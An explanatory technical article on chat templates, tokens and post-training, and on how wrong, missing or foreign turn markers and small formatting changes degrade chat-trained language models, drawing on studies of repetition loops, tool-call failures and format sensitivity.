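# Why chat-trained language models break when the prompt format changes

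## What is a chat format, and how does a model learn it?

A chat format, or chat template, is the fixed pattern that turns a conversation into the single string of text that a chatbot such as ChatGPT processes. A chatbot is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of ordinary documents, then on conversations that all use one chat format. The model's good behaviour comes to depend on that format to some degree. If the input marks the speakers' turns wrongly or has no chat format at all, the model can give a slightly worse answer or, at the other extreme, repeat itself for pages.

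Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, recorded such repetition in sixteen openly released chat models. They left out the template and gave each model only a short opening with no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." Most of the outputs were coherent, but in 6.8% of them the model fell into repeating one phrase, and more than 96% of those loops continued to the length limit. One of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models kept writing both sides of a polite farewell, the thanks and the reply. When the template added a few tokens around a similar opening, the same models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted.

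### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, a separate component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks, spaces and line breaks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives these numbers. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, built by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. It splits numbers into single digits, so "2025" becomes four tokens, and it has special tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces and up to three line breaks. A barely noticeable change in spacing can therefore give the model a different sequence of numbers.

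Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take a sentence that breaks off after telling how beautifully the water of Walden Pond is something. "Blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

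P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given".

To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generation ends when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a limit set by the operator. In the failure above, a model that has begun to repeat itself therefore continues until it reaches the limit, unless it produces the end token. That token almost never appeared in the loops that Kwon and Zou collected, where the limit was 4,096 tokens.

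### The base model and post-training

The first stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in ordinary documents. A base model continues a request as it would any other text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on how developers turn base models into assistants, Lambert (2026) explains that a base model might follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since documents often contain lists of such questions.

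Lambert also shows real outputs from two models given the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right answer, but the models differ in the kind of text they predict as the likely continuation.

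Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. Its two main stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In SFT, developers put example conversations with good replies into the template and train the model to predict the replies. The objective is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the training software masks the prompt. The user's message stays in the input as context, and only the reply's tokens count towards the error that training reduces, so the model is not trained to predict the message itself. The marker that closes the reply normally counts as part of it, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that this is how the model learns where a reply ends.

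SFT is small compared with pretraining. The Salamandra developers trained on 272,869 instruction examples twice, which took 12 hours for their 2-billion-parameter model and 16 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. The last phase of pretraining alone used 315 billion tokens.

A model learns a chat format quickly. Lambert suggests an exercise in which the reader fine-tunes a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written examples, and prints its answers to the same prompts every 50 steps. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should. Lambert also warns of "template-shaped slop", which appears when the learning rate is badly chosen and the model overfits. A model can apparently learn the form of a reply and still produce poor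 content.

RLHF usually follows SFT. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. SFT corrects one token at a time, while RLHF works on the whole reply and can push the model away from bad replies as well as towards good ones. Lambert credits SFT with teaching the format and the basic ability to answer, and RLHF largely with style. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

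Some chat models skip some of these stages. The Salamandra chat models described in the 2025 report, for example, had only SFT. Every stage uses the same template to format its training data.

### The template and its parts

A developer's program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The three usual roles are system, user and assistant. System messages contain standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. User messages contain what the person writes, and assistant messages contain the model's replies.

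Consider a list of two messages. The first has the role "system" and the content "Answer in one sentence." The second has the role "user" and the content "Why is the sky blue?" The template is a short piece of code, usually stored with the tokenizer, that goes through this list and writes out one string. In ChatML, a format from OpenAI that many open models have adopted, the string consists of these pieces, in this order and with nothing between them:

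| Piece of the string | Name of the part |
|---|---|
| A token that opens a message, the word "system", a line break | Role marker |
| Answer in one sentence. | Content |
| A token that closes a message, a line break | End-of-turn marker |
| The opening token, the word "user", a line break | Role marker |
| Why is the sky blue? | Content |
| The closing token, a line break | End-of-turn marker |
| The opening token, the word "assistant", a line break | Assistant-start marker |

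The string ends there, and the model continues it. In training, an assistant's reply always came after that last piece, so a reply is by far the most likely continuation. When the reply is complete, the model produces the closing token, and the software stops generating text.

A role marker identifies the speaker. An end-of-turn marker separates one message from the next and, after the reply, ends generation. The assistant-start marker marks where the model's reply begins. Without it, the model may continue the user's message, according to *Chat templates* in Hugging Face's documentation. The template leaves out the assistant-start marker when it prepares training data, because the list of messages already includes the reply.

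People often confuse the template with the system prompt, but Raschka clearly distinguishes them. A new template can change every boundary around every message, whereas a new system message changes one instruction.

Templates also differ from model to model. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, lists the templates of five popular models, all of them different. Qwen2.5 uses ChatML. Llama 3.1 wraps the role name in a header, Phi-3 has a tag for each role, and Mistral puts bracketed tags around the user's message. DeepSeek-7B-Chat has the plainest template, which gives each speaker's role in ordinary English, followed by a colon. Even Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which come from the same Mistral base model, use unrelated markers, and Hugging Face expects "drastically worse performance" from either one if it is given the wrong ones.

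Chat formats have never had an agreed standard. According to Asimov Addendum's article *Chat Templates*, OpenAI published ChatML in March 2023 and announced five months later that it would no longer document changes. It has since released a newer format, Harmony, with its GPT-OSS models. Harmony makes changes that a developer can't see in the list of messages. It adds the current date, the model's knowledge cutoff and settings for how long the model should reason. It also relabels the developer's system message as a "developer" message and keeps the system role for configuration.

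### One sequence of tokens

The model receives a chat as "just a sequence of tokens," as Hugging Face puts it, with no list of messages or separate channel for each speaker. Roles exist for the model only as patterns in that sequence. The word "user" after an opening token affects the model as it does because of the kinds of text that followed it in post-training.

How much a marker means before post-training depends on the format. The Salamandra developers reserved 100 tokens that played no part in learning the vocabulary, and later assigned two of them to ChatML's opening and closing markers. A reserved token presumably starts with almost no meaning and gains it from the training conversations. DeepSeek's plain names probably already mean something to the model, since interviews and transcripts on the web use similar labels.

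Because turns are only patterns in the text, a developer can make the model continue a half-written reply. Hugging Face's software has an option that removes the end-of-turn marker after the last message, so if that message is a half-written reply, the model continues it instead of starting a new one. Developers use this to set the opening of an answer, such as the first characters of a data file.

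Kwon and Zou measured how strongly these few tokens steer a model. They gave fourteen models the request "Write a metaphor about time." and drew fifty samples from each, once with the template and once without. With the template, the answers mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the same request also produced mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. One prompt is little evidence of how large the effect is in general, but the result shows that removing the template can make a model's output more varied as well as break it.

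### Off-distribution prompts

A prompt is off-distribution when input of its kind was rare or absent in training. For a chat model, the term is ambiguous unless one specifies pretraining or post-training. Web pages are familiar from pretraining but unusual in post-training, where nearly everything the model had to continue was a templated conversation. Such conversations are strange to most base models. Kwon and Zou's openings are like web pages in this respect, because many documents contain the word "Actually," followed by more text, but hardly any templated conversation begins with the model having to continue from that word.

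A mismatched prompt format affects both base models and their post-trained versions, which complicates any comparison between them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models degrade or copy boilerplate when they receive chat-style instructions, while post-trained models that receive raw text add an assistant's stock phrases, such as "Here is...". The paper therefore uses two prompts for each of 100 text openings in each of five domains. The base model received a document-style framing followed by the raw opening, and the post-trained model received an instruction in its own template, with a constraint drawn from the same opening.

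This is a sensible choice for a study of style because each model gets a familiar kind of prompt. But the two models then differ in their prompts as well as their training, so any difference in their output could come from either.

The two kinds of training also overlap. About 7% of the text in the last phase of Salamandra's pretraining came from a collection of questions and tasks with their answers. The developers joined each question to its answer with one of six separators, such as a space or a line break, to vary the format. The base model had therefore seen many requests and replies, though not in ChatML. Being off-distribution is a matter of degree, and an off-distribution prompt does not necessarily make a model fail. More than nine in ten of Kwon and Zou's untemplated outputs did not loop.

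### Perplexity

Testing whether post-training makes a model worse at ordinary documents requires measuring how well it predicts them. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the better of two models is the one that assigns the higher probability to a text neither has seen in training. Raw probability is awkward to use because each token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, and for a long text the result becomes too small for a computer to store. Researchers therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, and they average over the number of tokens so that long and short texts are comparable.

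Perplexity is the result of turning that average back into an ordinary number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] )

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came i-th. Lower perplexity is better. It would be 1 for a model that predicted every token with certainty, and 256,000 for one that spread its probability evenly over Salamandra's whole vocabulary. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

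For example, if a model gives the actual tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39. The mean of these logarithms is about −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83.

Suppose that another model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The first three logarithms are only about −0.11 each, but the last is −4.61. The mean is −1.23 and the perplexity is about 3.42, which is worse than the first model's because the one very low probability outweighs the three high ones. A plain average of the probabilities would rank the second model higher, at 0.68 against 0.375 for the first.

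A rise in perplexity can therefore have two different causes. The model may assign slightly lower probability to the correct token throughout the text, or it may assign very high probability to the wrong token in a few places. The second would happen if a chat model strongly predicted an assistant's stock phrase at the start of a news article. Perplexity alone does not distinguish the two, so a careful study will also look at individual tokens.

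If the test text was in the training data, the model will assign it an artificially high probability, making its perplexity too low. Perplexity is also an average per token, so scores are not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. This seldom affects comparisons between a base model and its own post-trained version, because they normally share a tokenizer.

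## What happens when the turn markers are wrong or missing?

The earlier conversation about the sky has the system message "Answer in one sentence." and the question "Why is the sky blue?" In ChatML, the correct string for this conversation contains five special tokens, three that open a message and two that close one. Developers rarely see this string, so they may not notice an error in the markers until the answers get worse.

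Engineers have counted the failures that some of these errors cause, but for others there are only developers' warnings or predictions based on how models learn the format.

### Missing markers

If the software leaves out the assistant-start marker, the prompt ends just after the user's end-of-turn token and line break. In the training data a new message always came next, so the model may well produce the missing marker itself and then answer. But SFT normally excludes the prompt from the loss, so the model has had little training in predicting whose turn follows. It may instead write a second user message, or plain text that belongs to neither speaker.

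The clearest measurement comes from *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, open-source software for running language models. The post reports a test of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 4,000 requests. Many of them should lead the model to call a tool, which means writing a structured request that a program carries out, such as a web search. Through Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. Through vLLM, it made 218 valid calls and tended to continue the conversation in plain text.

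vLLM dropped the option that adds the assistant-start marker before it reached Kimi's template, and gave no error message. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that a template function lists by name, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra settings. To confirm this, the author built the prompt string outside vLLM, with the marker in place, and sent it as raw text. Most of the failures disappeared.

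After Moonshot updated the template, valid tool calls rose to about a thousand (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). That test covered several repairs at once, so the marker's exact contribution is unknown, though the raw-text experiment suggests it was the largest. More than 300 other calls still failed the checks. In some, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can produce.

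The effect of a missing end-of-turn marker depends on what comes next. If the assistant-start marker is still there, the model receives the question mark directly followed by the token that opens a new message. That pair never appeared in post-training, but the opening token alone indicates that the user's message is over, so the model will probably answer normally. If nothing follows the question, the prompt ends in what looks like an unfinished user message, and the model will most likely continue it, perhaps with "Is it because of the sea?" Hugging Face's option for completing a half-written reply uses the same effect on purpose. Both predictions are based on the form of the training data, not on a test.

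In Harmony, the GPT-OSS format, a finished reply can end with either the ordinary end-of-message token or a "return" token, which also signals the software to stop generating. OpenAI instructs developers to replace the return token with the ordinary one when they save a reply for the next turn. If a program saves the raw output instead, the model receives a conversation in which every earlier reply ends with a token that should appear only at the end of new output.

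GPT-OSS models write their reasoning in separately labeled messages before they answer. OpenAI's general rule is to keep that reasoning in the history while the model is still working through tool calls, and to delete it once the model has given its final answer. The prompt for a second question therefore cannot be made just by adding text to the end of the old one.

### Markers made of the wrong tokens

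ChatML's opening marker prints as a short label between angle brackets and vertical bars, but the model should receive it as a single token with its own number. Harmony, the chat format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, works the same way. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a tokenizer from the family behind GPT-4o, with tokens added for the chat format, for a total of 201,088. The token that opens a message is number 200006. If a program encodes the marker's printed characters as ordinary text, the model receives separate tokens for the brackets, bars and letters. This input resembles a web page that describes a chat format, and it contains no actual turn boundary.

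How well a model handles such typed-out markers probably varies, since a large model may have seen them in many documents about chat software. But the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a reason to expect some loss. It compares ChatML with an older Anthropic format that put the plain labels "human:" and "assistant:" before each turn. A base model picks up these labels easily, but they are common words, and the model may find it hard to tell a label from the same word elsewhere. The Qwen developers chose ChatML because its special tokens do not appear in pretraining and so carry no other meaning. ChatML markers typed as ordinary characters lose that advantage, and they are less familiar than the plain labels.

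Turn markers can also appear where they don't belong. Many systems write out the whole conversation as text before splitting it into tokens. If a user asks what ChatML's closing marker means and types the marker in the question, a tokenizer without safeguards turns those characters into the real token. The user's message then ends at the marker, and the rest of the question falls outside any turn.

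Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 replaces the text template with a Python program that builds the sequence of tokens directly, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The markers never exist as text, so the tokenizer doesn't have to recover them.

An extra space or line break is a smaller error, but it also changes the tokens. If the prompt ends with two line breaks after "assistant" where training had one, some tokenizers, including Salamandra's, encode both as a single token, so the last token before the reply differs from the one that was always there in training. In plain-text templates, an extra space can cause trouble because many tokenizers store a word together with the space in front of it. If a program adds a space after "Assistant:", the space becomes its own token and the reply must begin with a word token that has no leading space, a sequence that is rare in any text. A capable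 model will usually recover from either change, but the size of the effect is hard to predict, as with a changed delimiter inside a message.

The Kimi K2 case involved more serious stray text. Some earlier assistant messages in the test conversations contained only a tool call and no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure, and Kimi's template, which expected plain text, printed that structure into the prompt, brackets and quotation marks included. The prompt then looked as if the assistant had written that text before calling a tool.

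Errors in the conversation history matter because the model imitates earlier messages. vLLM describes a related fault in the identifiers that label tool calls. When an earlier message contained an identifier in another system's style, Kimi K2 sometimes wrote its next one in a similar style. vLLM's software could not parse it and discarded an otherwise valid tool call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting all old identifiers before the model receives them. Repairing the prompt also made the problem rarer.

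A doubled start token leaves the turns intact. A model's vocabulary normally includes a beginning-of-sequence token, which Lambert lists among the few special tokens a model has before anyone adds a chat format. Many templates write this token at the start of the string, and many tokenizers add it automatically, so a program that applies the template and then tokenizes the result can give the model two. The ChatML string for the sky question doesn't contain this token, so it would be doubled there only if the tokenizer added it twice. The damage is probably mild because everything after the first two tokens is correct, but this too is a prediction.

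### Another model family's template

Using one model family's template with another family's model combines several of these errors. Google's Gemma models, for example, have their own tokens for the start and end of a turn, and their template names the assistant role "model". If a program sends Gemma the sky question in ChatML, the tokenizer will probably split ChatML's markers into ordinary characters, because they are not special tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. The role name "assistant" is also wrong. The model then has to infer from unfamiliar punctuation that the question is over and an answer is due.

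Hugging Face's expectation of "drastically worse performance" is a practitioner's warning. *Know When To Fold 'Em* describes a less obvious problem. The paper's method checks synthetic data while the model is still generating it and abandons bad outputs early. If the role tokens are incorrect, the check can abandon good outputs or let faulty ones through.

A model can score higher with another template than with its own. *CaLLM* (2026), a paper on adapting models to a series of tasks, reports two runs of an unadapted Gemma 3 model that differed only in the template. One used Gemma's own and the other used Alpaca, a plain-text format that labels the instruction and the response with ordinary words. On a set of eight tasks, the average score was 0.31 with Alpaca and 0.21 with Gemma's template. Alpaca did at least as well on every task, and the gap was widest where the answer needed a fixed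 structure, as in code completion. On a second set of nineteen tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, but Gemma's template did better on tasks that involved choosing among options and worse on those that involved writing text.

This result is surprising only if the Gemma 3 model was instruction-tuned, since a base model has no native chat format. Either way, it is a reason not to assume that a model's official template will score higher on every benchmark. Many benchmarks compare the output with a short reference answer, and a chat-style reply can lose marks for the extra words around the answer.

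### Wrong templates in hosted models

Most people who use an open model do so through a hosting company, whose software applies the template. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that host its GPT-OSS models, warns that a wrongly formatted prompt can cause "cascading generation issues" and will at least make tool calls worse. The guide includes a test script, on which a correct installation should produce no invalid requests and score above 90%.

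It's difficult to tell from outside whether a host has the template wrong. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises, examined four companies that served Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its method scores how far a provider's output departs from what a reference copy of the model would produce. Groq's output was close to the reference, while Hyperbolic's, Cerebras's and DeepInfra's departed further. A high score can mean that the provider has compressed the model to save money, which reduces quality, or that its tokenizer or chat template differs in a harmless way. The method cannot tell which.

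The software developer Simon Willison collected explanations for the uneven results of companies that hosted GPT-OSS-120B. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure, which had scored 80%, was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so every request ran at the medium level. In Harmony, this setting is a line of text in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high". The turn markers could therefore all have been correct while the prompt still differed from the one the customer had asked for.

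Later figures suggest that most hosts now run open models without major errors. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and the services that run them, used three evaluations to compare each hosted version of several open models with a reference installation. A majority of the hosted versions matched the reference. The lowest scorers wrote about half as many tokens per task as the reference, which Artificial Analysis links to output limits and reduced reasoning. This suggests that the template was not the cause, though a template error that shortened replies would produce much the same pattern.

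The serving software can also change a model's score when the prompt is identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a study that ran the same model with the same prompts on five different serving programs. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points. Some of the variation came from default settings that users could correct, and some from small numerical differences in computation. A customer who sees one host score ten points below another therefore can't conclude that the lower-scoring host has applied the wrong template.

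Some hosts now check for template errors. In *The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks describes the checks it runs before offering a model, including one for mismatches between the template on Hugging Face and the one the developer's own service uses. When the two differ, a host can copy the published template exactly and still give the model the wrong string.

### No template at all

Developers of chat models have warned against leaving the template out altogether. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on the first Gemma models, says that coherent output is possible without the format, but that the input is then out-of-distribution and the output will very likely be worse. OpenAI warns that GPT-OSS "will not work correctly" without the Harmony format.

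Kwon and Zou give the most evidence on what such output looks like. They tested sixteen models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters: two from GPT-OSS, two from DeepSeek, five from Llama and seven from Qwen. They used 36 prompts, six in each of six styles. The styles included openings like "Actually,", statements ("I want to talk about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), the beginnings of articles ("This article presents,") and prompts made only of punctuation. Each model produced 16,000 samples, for a total of 256,000.

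Most of the text was coherent. After removing the repetitive parts, Kwon and Zou asked a language model to label the subject of each sample, and it failed on only 3.8%. The rest covered law, cooking, archaeology, fashion and many other fields. A subject label is weak evidence of quality, since a rambling text can still be about cooking, but the labels show that a chat model without its template usually produces text on an identifiable subject.

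Kwon and Zou count an output as containing degenerate text when it meets three conditions:

- a phrase of at least 10 characters occurs in it;
- the phrase occurs at least five times in a row;
- the repeated stretch makes up at least 5% of the whole output.

A loop must therefore be at least 50 characters long to qualify, and in an output of 10,000 characters it must fill at least 500. The definition excludes text that drifts into nonsense without repeating itself, so the overall rate of 6.8% probably understates how often the output went wrong. The definition can also count harmless text, such as a line of 50 hyphens in a short output.

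The rate varied widely between model families, with degenerate text in 1.9% of DeepSeek's outputs and 10.3% of Qwen's. Seven of the sixteen models were Qwen models, so the overall rate of 6.8% would have been lower with fewer of them.

The loops usually began late. DeepSeek's started after about 3,000 characters on average, Qwen's after about 6,300 and GPT-OSS's after about 6,900, which is roughly a thousand words of English. Someone who read only the first paragraph of a model's output would miss nearly all of them. The repeated phrases averaged 186 characters, but GPT-OSS's averaged only 42 because it mostly repeated bits of formatting, such as the marks that open and close a block of code.

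Many loops consisted of text typical of chat. Phrases like "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate samples and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, compared with 0.6% of DeepSeek's. One DeepSeek sample repeated a data record containing a mathematics question labelled "human" and an answer labelled "gpt". Kwon and Zou could not tell whether the model had memorised the record from its training data or made it up. Some loops contained links to personal social media accounts, and the links in at least one Llama sample led to real accounts. So removing the template did not remove the effects of post-training. An assistant's polite closing phrases are still probable continuations, and if no end-of-turn token follows them, the model can repeat them.

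With no topic in the prompt, GPT-OSS also wrote mostly about programming (27.1% of its output) and mathematics (24.6%). The two subjects together made up 22.7% of Qwen's output and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Much of the GPT-OSS text read like work on a competition problem, and Kwon and Zou classified 68.2% of its programming text as advanced or expert level. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the subjects itself, which might have biased the result, but programming and mathematics still made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output when models from Google and Anthropic relabelled a subset.

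This clarifies OpenAI's warning. Without Harmony, a GPT-OSS model does not work as an assistant, because the input doesn't indicate that an answer is expected or where it begins. The model still produces fluent text, which often resembles its own reasoning on technical problems.

Kwon and Zou attribute the loops to the missing template, but their design cannot establish this because they did not measure how often the same models loop with the template on. Their comparison of metaphors about time, with and without the template, does not count loops. With the template on, the models often wrote short questions, but loops typically begin after several thousand characters, so part of the difference between the two conditions may come from length. A fairer test would ask for long texts in both.

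The study also has no base model, so it cannot show whether the 6.8% is higher or lower than the rate for the corresponding base models. Research from 2019, which Kwon and Zou cite, had already found that language models fall into repetition when they generate freely.

### Accuracy with and without the template

On tasks with a right answer, chat-trained models are sometimes more accurate without the chat template. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found this for all six models they tested, none of which is a base model. Their paper is about whether a model answers better if it skips or repeats some of its internal layers, and they ran the comparison only to decide how to prompt the models.

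Each model answered the same 200 mathematics questions twice, once as plain text and once inside its chat template. The prompt asked for only the final answer, in a box, and began with a worked example, "What is 1+1?", with 2 as the boxed answer. The models could write at most 50 tokens. The paper also compares several prompts on a set of 10,000 questions. One of these prompts used the template and presented the worked example as an earlier exchange, with the boxed 2 in its own assistant turn. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both tests.

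| Model | 200 questions: no template | 200 questions: template, example inside the user's message | 10,000 questions: no template | 10,000 questions: template, example as its own turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
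| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

In the smaller test, the losses range from half a point, or one question out of 200, to 39 points. A fall from 40% to 1% looks much more like a failure to finish than a loss of mathematical ability, which would cause a much smaller drop. In a chat, a model normally explains its answer, and with a limit of 50 tokens the explanation leaves no room for the result. With a templated prompt that had no worked example, 91.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers contained no boxed result.

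Verma shows how much such a limit can distort a score. He tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and changed only the maximum answer length. The score rose from 2.27% at 64 tokens, where every answer reached the limit, to 93.18% at 1,024 tokens, where almost none did. Westerhoff and colleagues' own data show a similar effect. Accuracy on their hardest questions rose from 5.6% to 37.0% when they let Qwen3-32B write 1,024 tokens instead of 50, still without a template.

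The larger test suggests that the division into turns mattered more than the template itself. When the worked example had its own user and assistant turns, Llama-3.2-3B scored 18.8% with the template and 19.2% without. Qwen3-32B did much better with the template, at 51.4% against 34.8%. The other four models also scored lower without it, but by at most about six points. The comparison is imperfect because the templated prompt also had different wording and a different program graded the answers. Still, an example in an assistant turn looks like a reply the model has already given, so the model is likely to produce another like it, whereas an example inside the user's message only describes the desired answer.

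Leaving the template out caused failures as well. Before Westerhoff and colleagues added the worked example, their untemplated prompt told the models to put the answer in a box and showed the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder into its reply on 43.8% of the questions. Qwen2.5-3B left out the box 99.5% of the time. The results from the six models show that a plain-text prompt with an example is a good way to get a very short answer. Finding out whether the template helps or harms their mathematics would require a test that gives them enough room to work the problems out.

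A test without any length limit gave the opposite result. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) counts a multiple-choice answer as correct if the right option is the model's most probable next token, so the model cannot run out of space. Adding the chat template raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 84.5% to 91.0%, and from 33.5% to 80.5% in a version of the task with symbols. Without its template, the chat model did hardly better on the symbol tasks than two base models from the slightly older Llama 3.1 series, which scored between 18.5% and 33.0%, also without a template. This is one chat model on one kind of question, but the lower accuracy without the template is the kind of loss that Gemma's developers predicted.

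*Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of English and French models, reports that some instruction-tuned models occasionally scored better without the template on particular tasks. It therefore evaluates every model on every task with and without the template and reports the higher score. This avoids penalising a model for a format mismatch, but it also tends to raise scores slightly, because the better of two noisy results is on average a little too high. A reader who sees only the higher score also cannot tell how much the model depended on its template.

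## How much do punctuation and layout inside a message matter?

Even inside a correct template, a user can write the same message in many ways. A question can follow "Question:" or "QUESTION -", answer options can be labeled with letters or Roman numerals, and a comma or a line break can separate two examples. These choices don't change the meaning, but they change the tokens the model receives. Its accuracy may change by a few points or, in the worst cases, by more than seventy.

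Most of the evidence comes from few-shot prompts, which give the model some worked examples before the question it has to answer.

### FormatSpread and the meaning of spread

The usual measure of this sensitivity comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They first defined which formats mean the same thing, using a grammar, or set of rules, that generates prompt formats. In this grammar, a prompt consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules set the characters between fields and the numbering of lists.

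Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. The grammar can therefore change "Passage" to "PASSAGE" but not to "Text". It also excludes layouts that people are unlikely to write, such as a line break after every label but none between the fields.

Spread is the best accuracy minus the worst across a set of equivalent formats:

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

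Here pᵢ is the i-th format, D is the set of test questions and m is the accuracy. If a model scores 70%, 69% and 40% in three formats, its spread is 30 points. The spread measures how much accuracy an unlucky choice of format can lose, but not how likely such a choice is. Adding formats can't reduce the spread, and Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads from studies with different numbers of formats are therefore not directly comparable.

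Testing every format on every question is expensive. FormatSpread, the program that Sclar and colleagues wrote for this purpose, draws a random sample of formats from the grammar and divides a fixed budget of test questions among them. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy:

θᵢ ~ Beta(α + Sᵢ, β + Nᵢ − Sᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of questions tried in format i, Sᵢ is the number answered correctly, and α and β encode a starting guess based on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, the program draws a random value θᵢ from each format's distribution, tests the format with the highest value on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives promising formats more questions but still gives little-tested ones a chance, because their distributions are wide.

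The program spends half its budget looking for the best format and the other half looking for the worst, by picking the lowest value in each round. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, an average of 160 per format, it came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the questions equally among the formats came within four points.

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with ten formats each. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the base model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A larger search with 320 formats on GPT-3.5, a chat model, found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Format therefore has a moderate effect on a typical task and a very large effect on a few.

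On one of those few tasks, identifying the kind of stereotype in a passage, replacing the colon after each label with a space raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. These figures come from probability ranking, which takes the valid option with the highest probability under the model as its answer. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the text that the model wrote, the colon format did better, with 61.2% accuracy against 33.2% for the space.

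No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on one model, it also won on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Mind Your Format* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with different templates. It found that no single component, including separators, was reliably bad, and that the best template sometimes combined weak components.

### One character between examples

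In those experiments, Sclar and colleagues always put line breaks between the worked examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, kept the wording and order of the examples the same and changed only the separator, trying a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They put the examples and the question together in one user message, inside each model's own chat template.

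The following prompt has one worked example and one question, with a line break as the delimiter:

```
Which planet is the largest?
A. Mars  B. Jupiter  C. Venus  D. Mercury
Answer: B
Which gas do plants absorb?
A. Helium  B. Neon  C. Carbon dioxide  D. Argon
Answer:
```

With a comma as the delimiter, a single character changes:

```
Which planet is the largest?
A. Mars  B. Jupiter  C. Venus  D. Mercury
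Answer: B,Which gas do plants absorb?
A. Helium  B. Neon  C. Carbon dioxide  D. Argon
Answer:
```

Su and colleagues measured the effect of this change on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions on subjects from history to mathematics. Replacing the line break with a comma lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 10.8 points, Gemma-2-9B by 8.7 and Llama-3.1-70B by 7.1. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o each gained about two points.

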